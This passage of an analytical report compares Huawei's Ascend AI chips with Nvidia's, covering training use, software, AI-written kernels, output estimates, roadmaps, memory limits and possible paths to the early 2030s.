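| Ant Group's Ling | 2025 | Ascend and Cambricon, mixed with Nvidia | not specified | Hugging Face |
| Baidu's Qianfan-VL | 2025 | more than 5,000 Kunlun P800s | further training of an existing model | Hugging Face |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | Ascend | part of the training | Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | post-training by a Huawei-led team | Shenzhen government |

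Post-training refines a model after pre-training, the long first stage, and usually takes much less computing. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the V4-Pro project adjusted all 1.6 trillion of the model's weights. That is a demanding test of memory and communication, but it is weak evidence that the same chips could run reliably through months of pre-training.

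The claim about V4-Flash is vaguer. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its chips did part of the training, but that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. "Part" could mean anything from a short final stage to most of the run.

Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reports that a growing number of laboratories are experimenting with moving earlier stages of training to Chinese chips. Her examples include LongCat-2.0-Preview, from the delivery company Meituan. These experiments are a change since 2025, but when V4 came out, the South China Morning Post still described leading Chinese models as reliant on American chips for training. No leading laboratory other than Huawei has published a utilisation figure for pre-training a very large model on Ascend.

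### Will the software improve quickly?

Epoch AI describes how Huawei could develop a feedback loop like Nvidia's. Chinese labs are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to use each one efficiently, and export controls push more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. That work exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Chinese labs also tend to publish their models and tools, so one company's improvements can help the others.

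According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek chose a number format for its V3.1 model to suit the next generation of Chinese chips. A little over a year after news of the failed R2 attempt, the company was releasing a full set of Ascend tools. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says it redesigned its M4 model around a shortage of computing power and made it 55 times as efficient in two months. Its founder, Yan Junjie, still gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

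Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and other Chinese chipmakers each have their own software platform, so work on one may not help the others. In 2025, several chipmakers formed an alliance to agree on common model formats and programming interfaces, but Tom's Hardware doubts that they can unify the lower software layers, because the chips differ too much. This fragmentation is a bigger problem for the smaller firms than for Huawei, whose market share is large enough to support a platform by itself.

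The other objection is that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. If they do their hardest work on Nvidia chips, Huawei gets less of the feedback it needs. The licence applications for 3.4 million American chips are only partial evidence of that preference, since companies short of chips will buy any they can get.

Huawei is likely to improve CANN quickly for the few model designs that Chinese laboratories use most. Researchers trying unusual designs will probably wait longer, because they need a broad range of good kernels and tools.

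### AI-written kernels

AI coding agents could remove part of CUDA's advantage by doing work that once took specialists years. He et al., mostly at Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer ModelBest, had agents write a complete training program for each of seven combinations of model and chip, with no human involvement once the work had started.

The agents first had to reproduce the results of an existing framework exactly, down to the last bit. Only then could they change the order of calculations, merge steps or rewrite kernels to gain speed. All seven programs ended up faster than the software they replaced. One model, MiniCPM5-1B, appears in the tests on both kinds of chip, which allows a rough comparison of utilisation:

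| | Existing framework | AI-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Ascend relative to H100 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The agents raised utilisation on both chips, but more on Huawei's Ascend, closing about half of its gap with the H100. They also overtook the existing software sooner on Ascend, after 3 to 5 rounds of accepted changes rather than 12 to 20. Huawei's engineers had probably left more easy improvements to find.

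Agents can also write good individual kernels. For one small model on H100s, agent-written matrix kernels were about as fast as Nvidia's, and an agent-written kernel for the backward pass of attention outperformed every human-written one in the comparison. He et al. published no such kernel results for Ascend, where agents have fewer public examples to learn from.

Chinese companies may not need American AI for this work. In a separate test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 wrote an Ascend training program that reached 24.9% utilisation, compared with 23.0% for the PyTorch version it replaced.

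AI agents are less of a threat to the rest of CUDA's advantage. In these tests, they needed a trustworthy framework to copy, which on Ascend meant software that already ran on CANN. VibeTensor, an earlier AI-written system, had no such reference and ran 1.7 to 6.2 times slower than PyTorch. An agent that exactly reproduces CANN's results will also reproduce any faults in CANN.

The tests were also small, and the comparison above used only two chips of each kind. With 32 Ascend chips, MindSpeed's utilisation on the same model fell from 40.2% to 33.6%, while an AI-written program reached 37.0%. Pre-training a leading model takes thousands of chips. At that scale, communication and hardware failures cause more of the losses, and these are harder for an agent to reproduce and test.

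## Total output and plausible paths to the early 2030s

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce slightly less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has less than a sixth of the computing power. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the figure would be about 0.5% in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

### Output in 2026

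Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips by estimating how much memory it can get from each source:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
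| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. By this estimate, Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei and each has 6.6 times the computing power, so Nvidia's total computing power is 26 times Huawei's.

Other figures support both estimates. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* reports that the Japanese bank Nomura expects 1.63 million of Nvidia's Rubin-family chips in 2026. If the rest of the 5.9 million are B300s, and Rubin's FP8 speed is half its FP4 speed, the total is about 24 million H100-equivalents.

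The estimate for smuggled memory is the least reliable. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. At the roughly $110 a Shenzhen broker has since quoted, the same revenue would equal memory for about 11,000 chips instead of 80,000, which would barely change Huawei's total.

### Why estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four

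Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 in September 2025, and Epoch AI uses 800,000.

Much of the difference probably comes from foreign parts. The 805,000 chips include 653,000 two-die 910Cs. If the rest have one die each, Huawei needed about 1.5 million dies, and TSMC had made 2.9 million for it. A count of only the chips made entirely in China could therefore be much lower than a count of everything Huawei shipped. Forecasters who didn't know how much foreign HBM Huawei had stockpiled would also have guessed too low.

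Some of the disagreement may be a mix-up. McGuire says SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, put the number of finished chips in 2025 at 200,000 to 300,000. Their September article gives a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026 and for chips that use only CXMT's memory.

Huawei's own statements provide a rough check on these estimates. TechNode reports that the company had deployed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix systems by September 2026. At 384 chips each, those systems contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Huawei made some of those chips in 2026, so the total doesn't show how many it made in 2025, but it makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

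### Two models of the gap

McGuire starts from public estimates of Huawei's output and assumes fast growth. His high case doubles his median case to test whether Huawei could catch up even under generous assumptions. Epoch AI instead calculates how many chips Huawei could make with its memory supply. The H100-equivalent figures given below for McGuire are calculated from his chip numbers.

| For 2026 | McGuire, median | McGuire, high | Epoch AI |
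|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Share that are 910Cs | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | 0.65 million | 1.3 million | 0.88 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's | about 2% | 4% | just under 4% |

McGuire expects the share to fall to 1% in 2027 in the median case and 2% in the high case. He assumes that each year Nvidia makes 50% more chips and introduces a better one. If Nvidia's next chip is late, those shares will be somewhat too low.

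### Other chip designers

Both models leave out other designers, such as Cambricon, which planned to make about 500,000 accelerators in 2026. McGuire rates Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80% of an A100, or about a quarter of an H100, so 500,000 of them would add roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000. The newer Siyuan 690 should add more per chip.

Morgan Stanley projects that Huawei will have 62% of the domestic market. If each company's share of computing power matches its market share, all Chinese designers together will produce roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 6% of Nvidia's output. Customers are buying from several suppliers. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a domestic cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards that Sugon, a Chinese server maker, showed in July.

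The Western total is also higher than Nvidia's alone. McGuire estimates that Google's TPUs added computing power equal to 34% of Nvidia's in 2025. If the same ratio holds in 2026, Nvidia and Google together will make about 31 million H100-equivalents, and the Chinese industry's output will be less than 5% of that. Counting AMD would lower the percentage further, but neither model includes an estimate of its output.

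### The roadmaps side by side

Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's per-chip lead will reach 17.5 times next year, based on a comparison of Rubin with the Ascend 950. Huawei has since brought the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. According to TrendForce, the original dates were the fourth quarter of 2027 for the Ascend 960 and the fourth quarter of 2028 for the 970. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) lists the 960DT's speed as 2 PFLOPS at FP8 and 4 PFLOPS at FP4.

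Nvidia has also revised its plans, cutting Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s but leaving its computing speed unchanged, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, also reports the cut.

The table uses the new figures. Its numbers for Rubin Ultra, an upgraded Rubin, are Epoch AI's estimates, and its numbers for the 970 and 980 assume that Huawei doubles computing speed each year, as it has promised.

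| | Huawei's best chip | Nvidia's best chip | Nvidia's lead at FP4 | Nvidia's lead in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 950DT: 2 PFLOPS, 4 TB/s | Rubin: 35 PFLOPS, 19.2 TB/s | 17.5 times | 4.8 times |
| Early 2027 | 960DT: 4 PFLOPS, 9.6 TB/s | Rubin | 8.8 times | 2 times |
| 2028 | 970: 8 PFLOPS, 14.4 TB/s | Rubin Ultra: 38 PFLOPS, 31 TB/s | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 2029 | 980: 16 PFLOPS | Feynman: no figures yet | unknown | unknown |

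The 17.5-fold gap already exists, and it should halve within a few months if the 960DT arrives on time. The gap changes abruptly whenever either company releases a chip, so a forecast can look good or bad for Huawei depending on the month it covers. The 4.8-fold gap for 2028 will also be brief, because Nvidia plans to release Feynman that year. If Feynman is twice as fast as Rubin Ultra, the gap with the 970 will widen to 9.5-fold.

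These ratios use Rubin's lower rating. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* lists 35 PFLOPS for training and 50 for inference. The higher figure is 12.5 times the 960DT's rating. Rubin may also perform better in use than its ratings suggest. NVIDIA reports that on one model, its cloud partner CoreWeave got ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a Blackwell rack, although neither company is a neutral tester.

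The lag in years has changed less than the ratio. At FP8, the 960DT roughly matches the H100 of 2022. The new schedule cuts its lag from about five years to a little over four. The 970 should come close to the B200 of late 2024, which reaches 9 PFLOPS at FP4. If the 970 arrives in late 2028, as first planned, the lag will be four years. If Huawei releases it a year after the 960DT, the lag will shrink to a little over three. Epoch AI's range of three to four years is still reasonable for the end of the decade, though slightly optimistic for 2027.

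The shorter lag in memory bandwidth should grow after the 960DT, because even the 970 has less bandwidth than Rubin has today.

Huawei has said only that the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter. The first complete 960 systems go on sale in the third quarter of 2027, so large numbers of chips may not be in use before 2028.

Nvidia's schedule is slipping in places. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relays SemiAnalysis' finding that circuit-board problems have delayed the denser rack for Rubin Ultra from 2027 to 2028. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive called the roadmap intact but did not address the delay. Nomura has cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin chips by 19%, citing weak HBM4 yields, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and cooling problems. But it raised its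 2027 forecast to 75,000 racks, or 5.4 million GPUs. If these are all Rubins, they will be equivalent to about 48 million H100s, twice Nvidia's total output in 2026.

### Splitting the output gap

Epoch AI also models a Huawei that uses only Chinese-made HBM. In 2026 it could make just the 240,000 950DTs in the first table, and Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI splits this gap into two factors:

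output gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9.1 times | about 100 times |

"Usable" HBM is what remains after losses in making the memory and packaging the chips. The first factor shrinks because CXMT and the smaller Chinese memory maker XMC are expanding from almost nothing. Timing explains part of the 73-fold gap in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM would be four times as large without its allowances for CXMT's gradual expansion during the year and the five-month production lag.

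The second factor grows partly because Nvidia's chips are getting faster. A Rubin has the same 288 GB of memory as a B300 but nearly four times the FP8 speed. Huawei's FP8 speed per gigabyte is also falling, from 10.4 TFLOPS on the 96 GB version of the 950DT to 6.9 on the 288 GB 960DT.

Releasing the 960DT early may therefore not increase Huawei's total output. In McGuire's model, which fixes the number of chips, replacing all 950s with 960s in 2027 would double Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. But if memory is the limit, Huawei would make fewer, better chips, and the 960DT provides a third less arithmetic per gigabyte than the 96 GB 950DT.

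Huawei could instead sell 960s with half the memory, 144 GB each. The same HBM supply would then be enough for twice as many chips, doubling the arithmetic per gigabyte. But SMIC would have to make twice as many logic dies, and each chip would hold smaller models or serve fewer users.

### Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic

Huawei looks better if output is measured as total memory bandwidth:

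| | Usable HBM | Bandwidth per gigabyte | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 0.96 times | 71 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 2.9 times | 32 times |

In 2026, Huawei's chips with domestic HBM have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's. By 2028, Huawei's total output is 3.2% of Nvidia's measured by bandwidth, the better measure for decode, but only about 1% measured by arithmetic. Nvidia's recent cut to Rubin's bandwidth should narrow the bandwidth gap a little further. Even so, the memory shortage affects both measures equally, and it explains almost all of the bandwidth gap in 2026.

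### Five paths

The paths below can overlap. The dates are estimates of when each could change China's total computing power noticeably.

| Path | Main condition | Timing | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hold and Chinese memory production grows | CXMT improves its yields and gives HBM more wafers | from 2028 | 12-layer HBM3E in volume; 960DTs with Chinese memory |
| Licences restore foundry access | the US relaxes its limits on chips of Chinese design | two to three years after the first licences | a softer final rule; TSMC or Samsung accepting new AI designs |
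| Stacked logic succeeds | Huawei can bond large, hot dies at a good yield | 2030 or 2031 | an Ascend with cache on a second die; phone chips with more of their logic folded |
| A Chinese EUV process arrives | a Chinese machine can expose wafers quickly and reliably | probably after 2032 | working test chips; a light source of several hundred watts |
| Nvidia chips replace domestic ones | both governments allow large sales | immediately for supply, later for Huawei's sales | approved chips arriving in China; falling Ascend prices |

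### If controls hold and Chinese memory production grows

This is the most likely path, since it needs no policy change or new technology. It is also the plan Huawei has announced.

For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, about 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing, and if it grows by half each year after 2028, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 5 to 8% of Nvidia's.

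Logic could become a bottleneck before then. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 980 will reach 16 PFLOPS at FP4, eight times the 950's speed. If transistor density rises by 20% and the design doesn't improve, each 980 will need about 13 dies of the 950's size. Making 3.7 million of these chips, the middle of Epoch AI's range, would take about 100,000 wafers a month at the yields in the earlier SMIC example. That equals the government's near-term target for the whole country's advanced production, which also has to supply phones and other AI chip designers.

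But forecasts based on HBM alone may be too low. The 950PR, which seems to use no HBM, provides 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and Cooter reports that its successor is due in the third quarter of 2027. If that chip also avoids HBM and matches the 960DT's computing power, a million of them would double Huawei's projected output for 2028.

Smuggling could also help, but not enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get domestically in 2028, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that much HBM would cost over $40 billion and calls the quantity implausible. At the broker's price, it would cost closer to $300 billion.

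### If licences restore access to foreign foundries

Restored access is the path closest to the original argument, in which Chinese designers use the same foundries as Nvidia. It would fix many of the problems with Huawei's individual chips. At the defect rate implied by the dies TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo, about 67% of 800 mm² dies would work, compared with 12% in the SMIC example, so Huawei could return to large dies. TSMC's N3P process would also double the transistor density of Huawei's chips.

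By a rough calculation, two maximum-size dies on N3P could hold about 4.2 times as many transistors as the 950's compute dies. Scaled up to fill them, the 950's design would reach about 4.2 PFLOPS at FP8 and 8.4 at FP4. That nearly matches the B300 at FP8, but Rubin would still be more than four times as fast at FP4. A higher clock rate would reduce the difference, and Huawei's engineers would have to make up the rest.

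**Memory** would still limit the number of chips. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, the output gap would fall from about 100 times to 11 if Chinese chips matched Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte. In 2026, the same change would have reduced the gap only from 200 times to 73. Patel and colleagues similarly conclude that, with unlimited HBM, China's existing logic capacity could have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000. A foundry licence would therefore be much more valuable if it also let TSMC package foreign HBM with the chips.

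Even then, Chinese firms would have to compete for scarce supplies. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, and TSMC can't package enough chips for its existing customers. Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of $107.6 billion in one quarter, about nine times what Huawei expects from AI chips in all of 2026. Nvidia can easily outbid Huawei for wafers and packaging, or pay for new factories in advance. Chinese firms could package TSMC's dies themselves, but their packages are smaller and probably less reliable.

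Huawei's software wouldn't improve just because another foundry made its chips. Faster chips might attract more developers to CANN, but Huawei would still have to write and tune the kernels.

The benefits would also take time. Huawei would need about a year to adapt a design to TSMC's process and another half-year to get working samples, so a licence in mid-2027 would probably lead to large shipments in 2029. Baidu's Kunlun unit and ByteDance, which were Samsung's customers until November, could restart much sooner. Chinese companies might also hesitate to depend on a licence that Washington could withdraw again.

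Full access for Huawei looks like the least likely of the five paths before 2030. Licences for phone chips, or a return to the rules of early November 2026, are much more plausible but would do little for AI accelerators.

### If stacked logic or Chinese EUV succeeds

If Huawei's first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, doubles the 980's assumed speed in 2030, it will reach 32 PFLOPS at FP4, slightly less than Rubin offers in 2026. Stacking would therefore help Huawei stay about four years behind once other methods stop producing gains, but would not by itself close the gap.

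Huawei's density target rises by only about 5% a year from 2026 to 2030, then jumps by 37% in 2031. Epoch AI suggests that a third layer might explain the jump, but export controls restrict some of the tools for adding one.

李's article attributes the Ascend 960's early arrival to the "tau law", Huawei's name for its broader approach to reducing delays in computing. But Huawei's roadmap has no folded Ascend chip before the 990, so the 960 is not evidence that folding works in accelerators.

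A Chinese EUV machine would let SMIC make denser chips in fewer steps and CXMT make newer memory. But getting from a first working chip to mass production takes a long time. ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV machines in 2010, and the first chips made with EUV in volume came out in 2019. If China takes equally long from the prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025, it will reach volume production in about 2034. China may be faster because ASML has already shown which approach works, but EUV is unlikely to affect the number of accelerators it makes before the early 2030s.

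### If China buys Nvidia's chips instead

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire modelled exports of 3 million H200s in 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so these exports would equal 3 million H100s, or 3.4 times the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make this year. McGuire estimated that China could not produce that much itself until 2028 or 2029.

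Actual sales are far smaller. Roughly 879,000 chips had been approved by late November 2026, but many had not shipped. If all the approved chips are H200s, they are worth almost exactly as much as Huawei's whole output for the year.

Supporters of such sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA and take customers from Huawei. But they take few customers from Huawei while it can't meet demand. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, and that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An imported H200 is therefore more likely to add to China's computing power than to replace an Ascend chip.

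Chinese chips are more likely to replace foreign ones if Huawei's output grows enough to satisfy its customers. The Chinese government can also tell companies to buy domestic chips, as it has before. Patel and colleagues point out that China sought self-sufficiency before the export controls, and argue that selling it chips would help it only until its own production has grown.

The effect on software is probably more important, because Chinese labs that train on H200s give Huawei less of the feedback it needs to improve CANN. The November 2026 rule has the opposite effect, because it limits access to American chips abroad and so gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to make Huawei's chips work.

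### The case for faster Chinese progress

Huawei has already beaten several forecasts, which is the best argument for faster progress. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. Huawei is now on course to make about 1.5 million, mainly because it designed a chip that doesn't seem to need HBM. Its next chip is also due nine months early.

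Memory supply is also improving quickly. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's lead in usable HBM falls from 73 times to 11 times in two years. Another two years at that rate would reduce it to less than 2 times. TechInsights describes a similar optimistic scenario for logic, in which foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity.

Huawei can also get more work from each chip. 李 reports Huawei's claim that its UnifiedBus network raises utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%, which would be equivalent to having 75% more chips. Outsiders now make up 61% of active developers on CANN, Huawei's software platform, which suggests that it no longer depends mainly on the company's own staff.

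Some people argue that export controls speed this up. Without controls, most Chinese AI companies would buy Nvidia's chips. Controls give Huawei guaranteed customers and make it worthwhile for China to pay for factories and tools that would lose money in an open market. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has spent over $9 billion on tools for its own factories, and that its toolmaking company, SiCarrier, recently raised $2.8 billion.

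This argument is convincing for controls on finished chips, which increase demand for Huawei's products. It is much weaker for controls on HBM and lithography machines, because these limit what Huawei can supply. The estimate that it could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM suggests that the memory controls have so far reduced its output far more than they have stimulated it. The net effect could be different over ten years if CXMT becomes a strong HBM maker partly because Chinese firms had nowhere else to buy.

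Together, the optimistic assumptions would put Huawei's 2030 output at the equivalent of about 32 million H100s. This requires Huawei to reach the top of Epoch AI's range, 18 million H100-equivalents, and get the full 75% improvement in utilisation while Nvidia's stays the same. Huawei's output would then be almost a third of Nvidia's likely 2028 output, or about a seventh of Nvidia's 2030 output if that grows by half each year.
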